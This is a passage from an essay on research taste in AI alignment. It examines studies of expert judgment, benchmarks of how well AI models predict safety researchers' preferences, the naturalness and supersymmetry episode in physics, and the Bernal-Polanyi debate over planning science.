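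Formulas do well partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales, then used those weights in a formula to judge new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own weights, but applied them the same way every time.

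A funder can't simply replace alignment researchers with a formula. Kahneman and Klein point out that building one takes a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Nobody has a list of several hundred old alignment agendas scored by how much each reduced the risk from AI. The interpretability researcher could still check her own consistency by rating thirty project ideas, then rating them again a month later without looking at the first ratings. If the two sets differ a lot and she has learned nothing new in between, much of what she calls taste is noise.

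### Choosing an experiment and choosing an agenda

As Nanda noted, experiments often give results within days, so an alignment researcher gets plenty of feedback on her choice of experiments. If the interpretability researcher runs two a week, she sees about a hundred results a year. Current models are also similar enough that what she learns from one often helps with another, so after a few years she may have a very good feel for which experiments will work.

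An agenda is a line of research that may take five years or more, such as trying to understand how models reason. She might choose two in a decade. She may never find out whether an agenda made later AI systems safer. If no disaster happens, that could be because her work helped or because there was never going to be one. Her one-year projects fall between these extremes. After a year she will know whether she can predict backtracking, but not whether that was the most useful thing to learn.

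Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some parts of a job and not others, which they think is the norm among professionals. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A professional who gets plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term judgments can become overconfident about long-term ones. An interpretability researcher might likewise feel sure about her agenda because her hunches about experiments keep turning out to be right.

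A 1992 review listed physicists, mathematicians, chess masters and livestock judges among the professionals with expertise, and stockbrokers and personnel selectors among those who performed poorly. A defender of taste could cite the review, but a physicist can be an expert at solving problems without being an expert at choosing them. Choosing an agenda for a field that is preparing for future AI systems seems closer to long-range forecasting than to solving an equation.

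Alignment researchers also get feedback that may mislead them. Praise, citations and job offers arrive long before anyone knows whether an agenda reduced risk, so a researcher may learn to pick problems her colleagues admire. Like the typhoid doctor, a famous researcher can also create the evidence that seems to confirm her hunch. If she calls a topic promising, students take it up because she said so, and their papers make it look promising.

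An experienced researcher may be able to recognise a good agenda by early signs, such as a steady supply of surprising results, but only if she has seen the outcomes of many earlier agendas, including some that showed the same signs and came to nothing. Alignment is too young to have many agendas whose outcomes are known.

### How often safety researchers agree

If alignment researchers share a skill at recognising good projects, they should often prefer the same ones. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), tested this while building a benchmark for AI models at Anthropic. They recruited 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers rated each proposal from 1 (a typical AI-written idea) to 5 (one worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and marked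 their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

The researchers first scored the proposals alone, with about six minutes for each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took the proposal that one researcher preferred and checked whether the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's arguments, preferred it too. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

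| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement across all judgments, which was 53% before and 49% after, both close to chance. Only judgments held with strong confidence after discussion showed clear agreement, at 68%, and they made up fewer than a fifth of the total. Agreement among strongly held judgments was 59% before discussion, but the 68% figure rests on about 60 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's original score with her partner's, agreement was only 57%, which suggests that talking did more than cancel out random errors.

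This result supports trusting confidence slightly more than Kahneman and Klein did. But people who have just defended an opinion against a colleague may be better at judging how sure they should be, and the researchers who felt sure before any discussion did little better than chance.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, use transcripts of the discussions to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of them, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. A conversation can often fix these problems. Another 5% came from uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question.

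The two largest groups are harder to settle. In 23% of cases the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. One researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. Both kept their rankings after discussing it. The remaining 19% had other causes.

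These figures don't show that safety researchers lack taste. Claude had written 80 proposals for each question, and a series of filters had cut them to three, so the worst ideas were already gone. The researchers gave a 2 or a 3 in 72% of their ratings, so they were often choosing between ideas they thought about equally good. Some were rating topics outside their specialty. A defender of taste could also object that spending six minutes on a page of text is very different from spending weeks with real data, and that some of the researchers had worked in the field for only six months.

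### Agreement is not accuracy

Nobody carried out the proposals in the TASTE study, so it measures whether researchers agree, not whether they are right. They could all be wrong in the same way, like mentors who picked up the same habit from their field. Klein's field often identifies experts by asking their peers, but Kahneman and Klein also require evidence that the peers' consensus reflects successful performance. The TASTE study had no record of success to check any consensus against.

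Agreement does say something about accuracy if we make some assumptions. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is really better, that two researchers each pick it with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

At 53% agreement, *a* is about 62%. At 68% agreement it is 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the researchers share some mistakes, perhaps because they trained in the same programmes, they will agree more often than independent judges of the same accuracy, and these estimates will be too high.

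Low agreement also doesn't rule out one excellent judge. If she is right 95% of the time and everyone else is guessing, she will agree with them half the time. A funder who saw only the ratings couldn't identify her. Grant reviewers in established sciences often disagree too, so safety research isn't unusual in this respect.

### What the models scored

To make the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was highly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the confident researcher's choice 77% of the time, which is the benchmark's estimate of human performance. This estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which repeated proposals were removed. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences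 that count as correct answers.

The 77% figure applies to easy cases, where someone saw a large difference and felt sure about it. It doesn't mean that safety researchers pick the better of two projects 77% of the time.

In the benchmark, an AI model predicts which of two proposals a particular researcher preferred. Of 19 models, the best was Fable 5 with 60%, only narrowly above chance, and the worst scored 41%. With more computing time to reason, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question most directly, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

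Examples of researchers' past ratings helped some models and hurt others. The models' explanations often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial from December 2025, in which they entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The team had picked the two from a set of 40, so some human taste went into the entries.

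### Learning taste from citations

Models do much better when they learn what a whole scientific community rewards. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one had significantly more citations. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended. It also picked the conference submission with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs. Training still helped when both papers came from the same researcher, so the model hadn't simply learned which names attract citations.

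Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why predicting citations was easier than predicting safety researchers' preferences. The model had hundreds of thousands of examples with clear feedback, and each answer combined the choices of many readers, whereas each answer in the TASTE benchmark comes from one person. The citation data also left out pairs of papers with similar citation counts, which would have been harder to tell apart.

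The trained model may have learned what becomes popular more than what is valuable. Tong and colleagues accept that citations are an imperfect measure and can miss papers that become influential late. They used a smaller version of the model to train another model to propose research ideas. Three AI models rated its ideas better than those of its untrained version about 80% of the time, but nobody tested the ideas. *TastyBench*, a test that Mahajan and colleagues posted on LessWrong in December 2025, also relies on how many citations a paper gets and how quickly. A funder looking for the overlooked safety problems that Wei Dai worries about would have little reason to trust a judge trained on citations.

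Anthropic compared models with researchers more directly, according to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. The company found moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed a model everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.7's step 50% of the time and Claude Mythos's 60% of the time.

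Anthropic chose moments when the human researcher had made a mistake, so the model's 50% win rate doesn't support the blog post's conclusion that the researcher's taste is no better than the model's. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the researcher chooses badly, the model will still choose well 80% of the time, so it should win far more than half of these comparisons. A model that wins only half could have worse judgment than the researcher overall, although some moments may be hard for both. The judge also knew the outcome, so hindsight may have affected its verdicts. The rise from 50% to 60% is better evidence that newer models are improving.

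### Copying taste without stating it

Individual taste may be easier to copy with a formula than by showing a model examples. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-computing researchers to choose between pairs of proposals. Their system scored each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth. It then used 15 of a researcher's choices to estimate the weight she gave each criterion, and added rules for particular circumstances. On new pairs it scored 0.693, compared with 0.479 for a leading AI model shown the same 15 choices. The score gives credit only if the system picks the same proposal whichever comes first, and it counts confident choices more heavily.

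Most of that success came from one general set of weights and rules, which scored 0.680 without any data on a researcher's own choices. The small gain from adding personal information could easily be chance, since there were only seven researchers with ten test pairs each. But some researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so one general formula can't match everybody.

If a system can predict a researcher's choices from written proposals, those choices must partly follow a pattern that somebody else could find, even if she can't say what it is. An ordinary AI model that copied her choices might not help much, because it would store the pattern in a huge set of numbers. If a funder asked the model to explain a choice, it could write reasons, but they might not be what produced the choice, so he couldn't rely on them any more than on the researcher's.

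A copy is easier to study than a person, though. A colleague could alter one feature at a time in 500 proposals and see how the copy's output changes, but the researcher would soon lose patience if he asked for her reaction to each change. If the copy is a formula like the one Fan and colleagues built, he can read the weights and ask her whether she agrees with them.

Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to complete. The safety researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' ratings of importance were almost unrelated to the researchers' preferences, although they closely matched the models' own preferences. The researchers may have cared more about novelty than importance, or the models may have judged importance poorly. Either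 way, the researchers could now discuss how much novelty should count.

A copy of a researcher's taste keeps her consistent biases, just as a student can pick up a mentor's. A funder who used one such copy to sort a thousand proposals would apply the same biases to all of them, whereas ten researchers with different tastes would probably let some unusual projects through.

We have to compare people's judgment with results to know whose is worth copying. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care for newborns who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before its blood tests came back positive, but who at first couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings,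 and the researchers turned them into a training course. The blood tests had shown that these nurses were worth questioning. An alignment researcher can similarly check her hunches about experiments by predicting the results, but she has no equivalent check yet for her choice of agenda.

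## What happened when physicists let beauty guide them?

Alignment researchers have no check yet on their choice of agenda, and theoretical physicists were in a similar position for about thirty years. From the early 1980s, many of them worked on theories they found beautiful but existing experiments could barely test. Then the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) began colliding protons near Geneva.

### What physicists find beautiful

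A theory may appeal to physicists because it has a symmetry, meaning that its laws stay the same when something changes, such as the direction an experiment faces. It may also appeal to them because it unifies things that seemed separate or makes few assumptions. Murray Gell-Mann's 1964 theory had all three qualities, using a symmetry to explain hundreds of particles as combinations of just three quarks.

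Naturalness is a more technical standard. A theory is natural if it doesn't depend on an unexplained balance between very large numbers. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, calls this "numerical naturalness". It is a stated criterion that any trained physicist can apply by calculation. Giudice separates it from "structural naturalness", a feeling that a theory is simple and beautiful, which he considers too subjective to measure. Structural naturalness resembles research taste.

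These standards can conflict. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (Branahl, 2024) argues that physicists' aesthetic criteria all come down to a desire for simplicity, but that physicists keep changing what they mean by it. Stephen Hawking thought the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and every force except gravity, was ugly because it contains 24 free parameters, numbers that nobody can derive. Supersymmetry, which many physicists admired for its simplicity, adds only one symmetry to the Standard Model, but it doubles the number of particles and can have as many as 105 free parameters.

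### Dirac's case for beauty

Albert Einstein was very confident in general relativity, his theory of gravity. When asked what he would have done if observations of the 1919 eclipse had contradicted it, he said he would have felt sorry for the dear Lord. Paul Dirac had a similar success when he found a simple equation for the electron that was consistent with relativity. The equation required a new particle, the positron, which experimenters later discovered.

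Dirac (1963), in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature*, defended beauty as a guide to physics with a story he had heard from Erwin Schrödinger. Schrödinger's first equation took relativity into account but gave the wrong results for hydrogen, and he dropped the work for some months. Then he noticed that a rougher version without relativity fitted the data, and he published that. The first equation had failed because it left out a property of electrons called spin, which nobody yet knew about. Dirac concluded that it is more important for equations to be beautiful than to fit the data.

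The story supports the weaker lesson that a researcher shouldn't abandon a good idea at the first bad result. The equation Schrödinger dropped turned out to describe particles without spin, so he was right that it didn't work for the electron. Dirac also limited his advice to people with "really a sound insight", and a physicist can't tell from the beauty of an equation whether she has one.

Dirac's own sense of beauty misled him at least once. He noticed that three ratios in physics were all close to 10^40, including the ratio of the electric force to the gravitational force between a proton and an electron. He thought this couldn't be a coincidence, and inferred that the strength of gravity changes as the universe ages. But as Giudice explains, the Sun would then have boiled the oceans when there was already life on Earth. Robert Dicke found a better explanation. People can exist only after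 stars have made elements such as carbon and before the stars burn out, so anyone who measures these ratios will find them about this large.

### The argument for supersymmetry

The best-known case of trust in naturalness concerns the Higgs boson, a particle linked to how other particles get their mass. Physicists measure mass in units called GeV. A proton's mass is about 1 GeV, and the Higgs's is 125. Quantum fluctuations add to the square of the Higgs's mass, and Giudice gives the approximate size of the addition:

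addition = 0.01 × *Λ*²

Here *Λ* is the highest energy, in GeV, at which the Standard Model still holds. Suppose *Λ* is 100,000. The addition is then 100,000,000, but the square of the observed mass is 125², or 15,625. Something else in the theory must therefore contribute −99,984,375. If that number were 0.1% smaller in size, the Higgs would have a mass of about 340 GeV.

If the Standard Model remains valid up to the energies where quantum effects on gravity become important, the two contributions must cancel to one part in 10^32. Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide. He and many others thought it more likely that new particles remove the need for this cancellation than that it happens by accident. If new particles change the theory at about 1,000 GeV, the addition is only about 10,000, and nothing has to cancel it precisely.

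Supersymmetry gives every known particle a heavier partner, or superpartner, whose effect on the Higgs cancels most of the original particle's effect. The remaining effect grows with the superpartners' masses, so the theory needs its own fine balance if they are much heavier than the Higgs. Anyone who believed in supersymmetry because of naturalness therefore had reason to expect superpartners within reach of the LHC.

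Naturalness had worked before. Mary Gaillard and Ben Lee used this kind of reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark before anyone had discovered the particle. Giudice lists other examples, including the positron, but admits that physicists worked out the naturalness argument for those only afterwards. He also says that naturalness clearly fails for the energy of empty space, where it implies that present theories should break down at energies far below those at which they work well.

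### A number for naturalness

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice defined a numerical measure of naturalness. According to *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019), they used it to derive predictions that experiments could test. Their measure, Δ, is the largest percentage change in the squared mass of another particle, the Z boson, when any one of the theory's parameters changes by 1%. A similar calculation for the Higgs example gives about 6,400 (99,984,375/15,625).

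Physicists considered a theory unnatural if Δ, a measure of fine-tuning, was much greater than 10, which corresponds to a tuning of 10%. By that standard, they should have found superpartners at LEP2, the LHC's predecessor, but they didn't. By 2008, supersymmetric models could pass experimental tests only with a tuning of a few per cent, and many theorists accepted that much tuning. In 2001, the physicist Gordon Kane had predicted that the masses of superpartners couldn't be very much larger than the Z boson's (about 91 GeV).

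Giudice nevertheless said in advance what would count against him, writing in 2008 that the naturalness criterion would fail if the LHC found no new phenomena at energies of around 1,000 GeV. In *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*, Giudice (2017) recalls that when someone asked at breakfast in 2003 what the LHC would find, his colleague Guido Altarelli answered that it would find nothing except the Higgs. Altarelli distrusted elaborate theories that seemed to ignore the results from LEP. His taste served him well here, but one correct guess, remembered by an admiring friend, is weak evidence that it was generally reliable.

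### What the LHC found

Physicists at the LHC discovered the Higgs in 2012 but have found no superpartners. In *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025), which runs one of the collider's detectors, analyzed data collected up to 2023. In the models it tested, it ruled out gluinos, the partners of the particles that hold quarks together, below 2,250 GeV, or 18 times the mass of the Higgs. It also ruled out squarks, the partners of quarks, up to 1,700 GeV.

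These limits depend on simplified assumptions about how superpartners decay. In *Supersymmetric model assumptions*, Takahashi (2026) warns physicists to treat the limits with "extreme care" because they may not apply to realistic models. Some light superpartners are also hard to detect. In *ATLAS surpasses LEP limits in search for compressed higgsinos*, the ATLAS Collaboration reports a search for charged partners of the Higgs that decay into particles only slightly lighter than themselves. For mass differences between 0.3 and 2 GeV, the search ruled out all such partners only below 126 GeV.

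The LHC has ruled out the particles many physicists expected across much of the range where naturalness led them to look, but it has not disproved supersymmetry. Some physicists still find the theory attractive. The abstract of *SUSY Search summary with VBF Signatures in Compressed scenarios*, an ATLAS talk from July 2026, calls it one of the most compelling extensions of the Standard Model.

### Hossenfelder and her critics

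In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that the pursuit of mathematical beauty had led her field astray. *Lost in Math?* (Butterfield, 2019), a philosopher's review of the book, quotes her conclusion that naturalness "is just not correct". Hossenfelder also thought that physicists had concentrated on too few research programmes.

One of her arguments would apply even if the LHC had found superpartners. A physicist who calls a balance of numbers unlikely needs an estimate of how often it would arise by chance. A gambler can learn how often two dice come up sixes by throwing them many times, but physicists have only one universe to observe, so they have to assume how probable each value of a parameter is. Somebody who makes a different assumption may find the same balance unremarkable.

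Butterfield accepts much of this but thinks Hossenfelder makes physicists sound more naive than they are. He says those who appeal to beauty know that their sense of it is fallible and shaped by past successes. He adds that a lack of progress doesn't necessarily mean physicists chose the wrong approach, and that supersymmetry may be worth studying to understand other theories even if it doesn't describe nature.

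The Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek disagreed more strongly in *Has elegance betrayed physics?* (2018). He points out that symmetry helped physicists discover the Standard Model, and he blames the slow progress largely on that theory's success. He thinks Hossenfelder's real target is self-satisfied physicists who no longer care whether experiments support their ideas. Giudice accepts that the LHC's results challenge naturalness, but he doesn't think they remove the puzzle about the Higgs. He compares a physicist who drops the question to a doctor who can't find a diagnosis and declares the patient healed.

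Naturalness may not have been a matter of beauty. According to *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019), Hossenfelder herself doesn't count it as an aesthetic criterion, though she blames it for spreading the belief that nature is beautiful. Giudice derives it from a standard method for describing physics at low energies without knowing what happens at higher ones. If he is right, the missing superpartners count against a technical argument as much as against physicists' taste.

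### Beautiful because it worked

The philosopher James McAllister has an explanation that fits both Dirac's successes and the trouble with supersymmetry. He argues that scientists come to see beauty in whatever features their recent successful theories had, until a scientific revolution overturns that standard. In 1595, for example, Johannes Kepler explained the spacing of the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids between their orbits, and the result fitted the measurements of the time. Physicists now think the distances are accidents of how the solar system formed, and few would look for beauty in them.

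If McAllister is right, a sense of beauty is somewhat informative because it summarises what has worked. It should be most useful when new problems resemble old ones. Symmetry had helped with quarks and the rest of the Standard Model, so physicists had reason to expect it to help again, but they were now relying on it at energies nobody had explored. Similarly, the interpretability researcher may like the regular shape in her backtracking plots because regular shapes led to discoveries in earlier models.

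*Propagating Facts into Aesthetics*, an online essay, suggests deliberately updating one's taste. Someone who accepts an argument but finds its conclusion ugly can let the facts gradually change what she finds beautiful. For example, a supersymmetry theorist could ask herself whether a theory with an unexplained balance still seems as ugly after the LHC's results.

### Why stating the criterion wasn't enough

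Critics of taste often want researchers to put their criteria into words. Physicists did that with naturalness and even gave it a formula, but they couldn't tell from the formula whether nature obeys it. They also still had to use judgment. Barbieri and Giudice chose 10 as the highest acceptable value, though nothing in physics required that number. *Naturalness and Naturalness Criteria* (2018) argues that their widely adopted measure doesn't reflect naturalness correctly. Some theorists made their models look less finely tuned by adding special relations between the parameters, and Giudice found it hard to tell whether this was a real improvement.

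This gives little support to defenders of taste, because unstated judgment didn't protect the field either. Many experienced physicists found supersymmetry beautiful and chose to work on it. The formula at least let them calculate roughly where superpartners should be, so everyone could see when the particles failed to appear. A theorist who had said only that supersymmetry felt right could have kept saying so whatever the LHC found.

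The correction came mostly from experiments, which took a long time. Theorists began building realistic supersymmetric models to solve the Higgs problem in 1981, and most of them kept believing in naturalness until after the LHC's first results more than thirty years later.

### Attractive mathematics in alignment

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked on alignment, came to distrust beautiful theory after spending years on Bayesian machine learning, which uses probability theory to represent how uncertain a model should be. In *Two rules for good research taste*, he writes that the field's strong theoretical justification attracted him, and that he hoped mastering such difficult mathematics would show him truths that few others could reach. An impressive early result also helped draw him in, but it turned out to be largely a one-off. After trying nearly all of the field's ideas, he understood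 why they would never work, and felt that his seniors had misled him.

He now avoids heavily mathematical research that offers promise instead of results. He also distrusts theories that hold only for infinitely large networks, though he concedes that one led to a useful method. He dislikes singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn that the alignment organisation Timaeus builds on. He is somewhat reassured that Timaeus's leaders are also wary of pursuing the theory just because it is attractive.

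Academic taste can also reward qualities other than elegance. Steven Byrnes, a physicist before he turned to AI safety, warned in a 2024 LessWrong essay that academics favour work that looks novel, fashionable and difficult. As a graduate student, he helped show that a fashionable class of materials produces electricity under a lamp, as many other materials do. The effect wasn't especially strong or useful, but the two papers he co-wrote have about 2,300 citations in total. In alignment, he cites a 36-page paper that made essentially the same point as a few sentences in a blog post. Byrnes thinks that a researcher with a mistaken picture of a successful project will develop mistaken taste, and probably won't notice, because her standards will look to her like good science.

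People studying AI systems that don't exist yet can't easily follow Garriga-Alonso's rule, because they can't produce results from those systems. Defenders of theory can point to general relativity. A reader's comment on Math with Bad Drawings' *When the Math Is Pretty but the Truth Ain't* (2018) quotes the LessWrong essay *Einstein's Speed*, which argues that Einstein could work out the form of a new law from the character of known laws, without first observing its precise effects. But Dirac also reasoned from what he took to be the character of physical law when he concluded that gravity changes over time.

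Theorists have a better defence when they do what Paul Christiano does and search for plausible stories in which a training method fails, because this approach relies less on nature being elegant. An ugly story is as useful as a beautiful one. A researcher who proves an attractive theorem about an idealised AI needs real systems to resemble the ideal, and she may not find out whether they do until developers have built them.

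## What is gained and lost when planners and managers demand reasons?

The theorists who spent decades on supersymmetry answered mainly to other physicists. In Britain in the 1930s and 1940s, scientists argued about whether science should work that way, or whether somebody should plan research for the public good.

### Bernal's case for planning

J. D. Bernal, a leading crystallographer and a Communist, published *The Social Function of Science* in January 1939. As Pielke's *In Retrospect* (2014) explains, Bernal treated usefulness as the central aim of science and the purpose of state support for it. He also compiled the first estimates of what governments as a whole spent on research.

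Bernal gives his reasons in a 1938 essay, also called *The Social Function of Science*. He thought hunger and most disease persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems, and that withholding money from useful research was almost as bad as starving people. He also complained that scientists had no account of how they make discoveries and put them down to genius, "which it would be impious to attempt to explain". He wanted a "science of science" instead, and would probably have considered the interpretability researcher's feeling about her backtracking plots worth investigating.

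Bernal thought scientists could work without orders. In the same essay, he wrote that they work together willingly because each depends on the results of others, and that they act on advice. But he wanted conscious control of society as a whole, with science serving it, and he called the Soviet Union the one state where science was fulfilling its proper function. According to *Western Influence or Local Efforts?* (Kislenko and Kulczycki, 2026), Soviet scholars had been discussing how to plan research since the 1920s. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) describes moderate British scientists in the same movement as Bernal who only wanted their profession to take more part in public affairs.

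### The Society for Freedom in Science

Michael Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and met Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik. Fehér recounts in *Science and Liberalism* that Bukharin told Polanyi that people distinguished pure from applied science only because of conflicts within capitalist society. Polanyi came home alarmed, and in 1939 he and the Oxford zoologist John Baker separately published criticisms of Bernal's book. Baker then wrote to 49 scientists proposing a society to defend pure science, and in 1941 he, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley drafted its principles.

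The Society for Freedom in Science required members to agree that university scientists should be free to choose their own problems, and that outsiders shouldn't control university appointments or decide how universities spent their research money. According to the Society's account of its origin and objects (1953), members could accept directed teams for some problems. They objected only to universities routinely making new staff join one.

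The Society had trouble getting a hearing at first, and *Nature* refused to publish its statement of aims. By the end of 1945, its speakers met almost no opposition at a meeting of the British Association, where planners had recently dominated. According to the Society's own history, the public had turned against communism by then, so its success is weak evidence that it had the better arguments.

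### The jigsaw

Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) contains his best-known argument against planning. Suppose you need to finish a huge jigsaw quickly, with as many helpers as you like. If you divide the pieces equally and have everyone work alone, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. If you give each helper a complete copy, the group will hardly do better than its best member. The helpers should work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible and look for the next one.

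Polanyi compared scientists to helpers working on a puzzle together. If a director told every helper what to do, the group could do only what one person could work out. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate themselves as the helpers do, by reading one another's published results. Each scientist knows her own part of the puzzle best, so she should choose her next step. He concluded that central direction would bring scientific progress almost to a standstill.

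As Fehér points out, the jigsaw shows at most that direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. Direction could even help if some pieces matter more than others. Suppose one corner of the picture is a map that somebody needs by Friday. Helpers left to themselves will work wherever pieces are easiest to fit. A director could improve on this by asking ten of them to work on the corner, even without knowing which pieces belonged there. Alignment researchers would be in a similar position if they had only a few years to make powerful AI systems safe.

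Polanyi's argument for leaving researchers alone also works only if they can see one another's results and adjust their own work to them. A researcher who hides her results, as MIRI and some of Collins's laser builders did, can't rely on it.

Some kinds of central organisation would help researchers see one another's work. In 1948 Bernal proposed that a central body collect and distribute scientific papers, largely replacing journals. The proposal's supporters dropped it after the Society for Freedom in Science campaigned against it, but a central body could distribute papers without directing what anyone studies.

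Polanyi also argued that planners can't aim science at useful results because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and couldn't think of a single technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The atomic bomb, which releases energy in accordance with *E* = *mc*², followed a few months later. Einstein couldn't have foreseen the bomb in 1905, but thousands of people were already building one when Polanyi and Russell gave their answer. Planners may be unable to foresee the uses of a line of research when it begins, but well informed about them forty years later.

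His other evidence was an attempt at planning that he took part in. In 1945 a British committee that funded universities worried that appointments were following fashion, and asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later, the Royal Society recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities took almost no notice. Polanyi thought this proved that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do by themselves. But the episode shows only that the universities could ignore the advice, since nobody made them follow it.

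### Freedom from planners, but not from colleagues

A defender of research taste might cite Polanyi in support of following her hunches without answering to anyone. But Polanyi expected scientists to judge one another severely, by three standards:

- **Plausibility.** A contribution has to be believable in the light of what scientists already think they know.
- **Scientific value.** This combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and how interesting the subject is in itself.
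- **Originality.** Scientists measure this by how much a discovery surprises them.

The standards of plausibility and value encourage scientists to conform, while the standard of originality encourages them to dissent. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments whose results, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no mistake, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring them. He accepted that scientists sometimes suppress good work in this way, but thought this was justified to keep out cranks.

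No scientist can judge all of science, but Polanyi argued that each can judge her own specialty and those next to it. A chemist can assess some physics, and a physicist some astronomy, so overlapping judgments link every field. Scientists apply their standards when they make appointments, referee papers and award grants. If those standards are partly tacit, as Polanyi believed, the judges may be no more able to explain a rejection than the researcher is to explain her hunch.

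The backtracking researcher could use Polanyi's argument to resist a minister who told her what to study, but not to dismiss a colleague who found her project implausible. Polanyi deliberately left usefulness out of his three standards, so they don't cover a funder's question about whether her work will make AI less dangerous.

Polanyi left it out because he was writing about pure science. Fehér shows that his argument relies on a sharp division between pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and applied science, which serves an outside purpose. Polanyi thought direction did no harm in applied science and might even be necessary there. Fehér objects that Polanyi illustrated the division with examples but never proved it. Alignment research has a practical purpose by definition, so much of it may count as applied science, where Polanyi accepted direction. The backtracking project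 is harder to place, because the researcher mostly wants to know what the pattern is.

### Lysenko's tomatoes

The Soviet Union, which Bernal had held up as a model, became the planners' greatest embarrassment. Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that breeders could change heredity by changing the conditions in which plants grew. *Papers on the Soviet Genetics Controversy* (Dale, Fisher and Baker, 1949) describes how he won. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, lost his post and died sometime between 1941 and 1943. The Soviet Academy of Sciences never answered the Royal Society's enquiries about when and where he died. In August 1948, the Academy restricted all research and teaching on heredity to Lysenko's doctrine.

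The demand for practical results probably helped Lysenko. Soviet authorities told scientists that their job was to serve people's material needs, and he promised better crops. Baker acknowledged that genetics was already of some use in farming and medicine, but he thought most of its practical value lay in the future. Geneticists who could say only that their theory was true had less to offer officials who wanted results soon.

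Yet the officials don't seem to have checked what Lysenko promised. The geneticist Ronald Fisher noticed that Lysenko's 1948 address described only one experiment, in which he claimed to have changed the heredity of a tomato by grafting. Tomatoes are easy to graft, so anyone could have tested the claim within a year, and a planner could have asked to see the results. Lysenko didn't suggest such a test to his audience, but told them that Stalin took a personal interest in the matter.

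Geneticists who disagreed also risked prison or death. Britain directed much research during the war without arresting scientists for their theories, so Lysenko's rise is stronger evidence against letting a dictatorship settle scientific questions than against planning. Sheehan, who defends Bernal in *J D Bernal*, says there was a real debate about heredity and environment, and that Soviet farming had urgent needs. But she accepts that Bernal, himself committed to genetics, should have dealt with Lysenko more clearly.

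Scientists following Polanyi's standards would have stopped Lysenko early, but they would have discouraged him just as firmly if he had been right. In 1962 Polanyi wrote that anyone proposing to test again whether organisms inherit acquired characteristics, as Lysenko believed they do, would be severely discouraged.

### Radar and the bomb

In January 1943, some of Britain's most eminent scientists filled a London hall to discuss planning. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of British radar, presided. Bernal told the audience that the war had taught scientists to work quickly and effectively.

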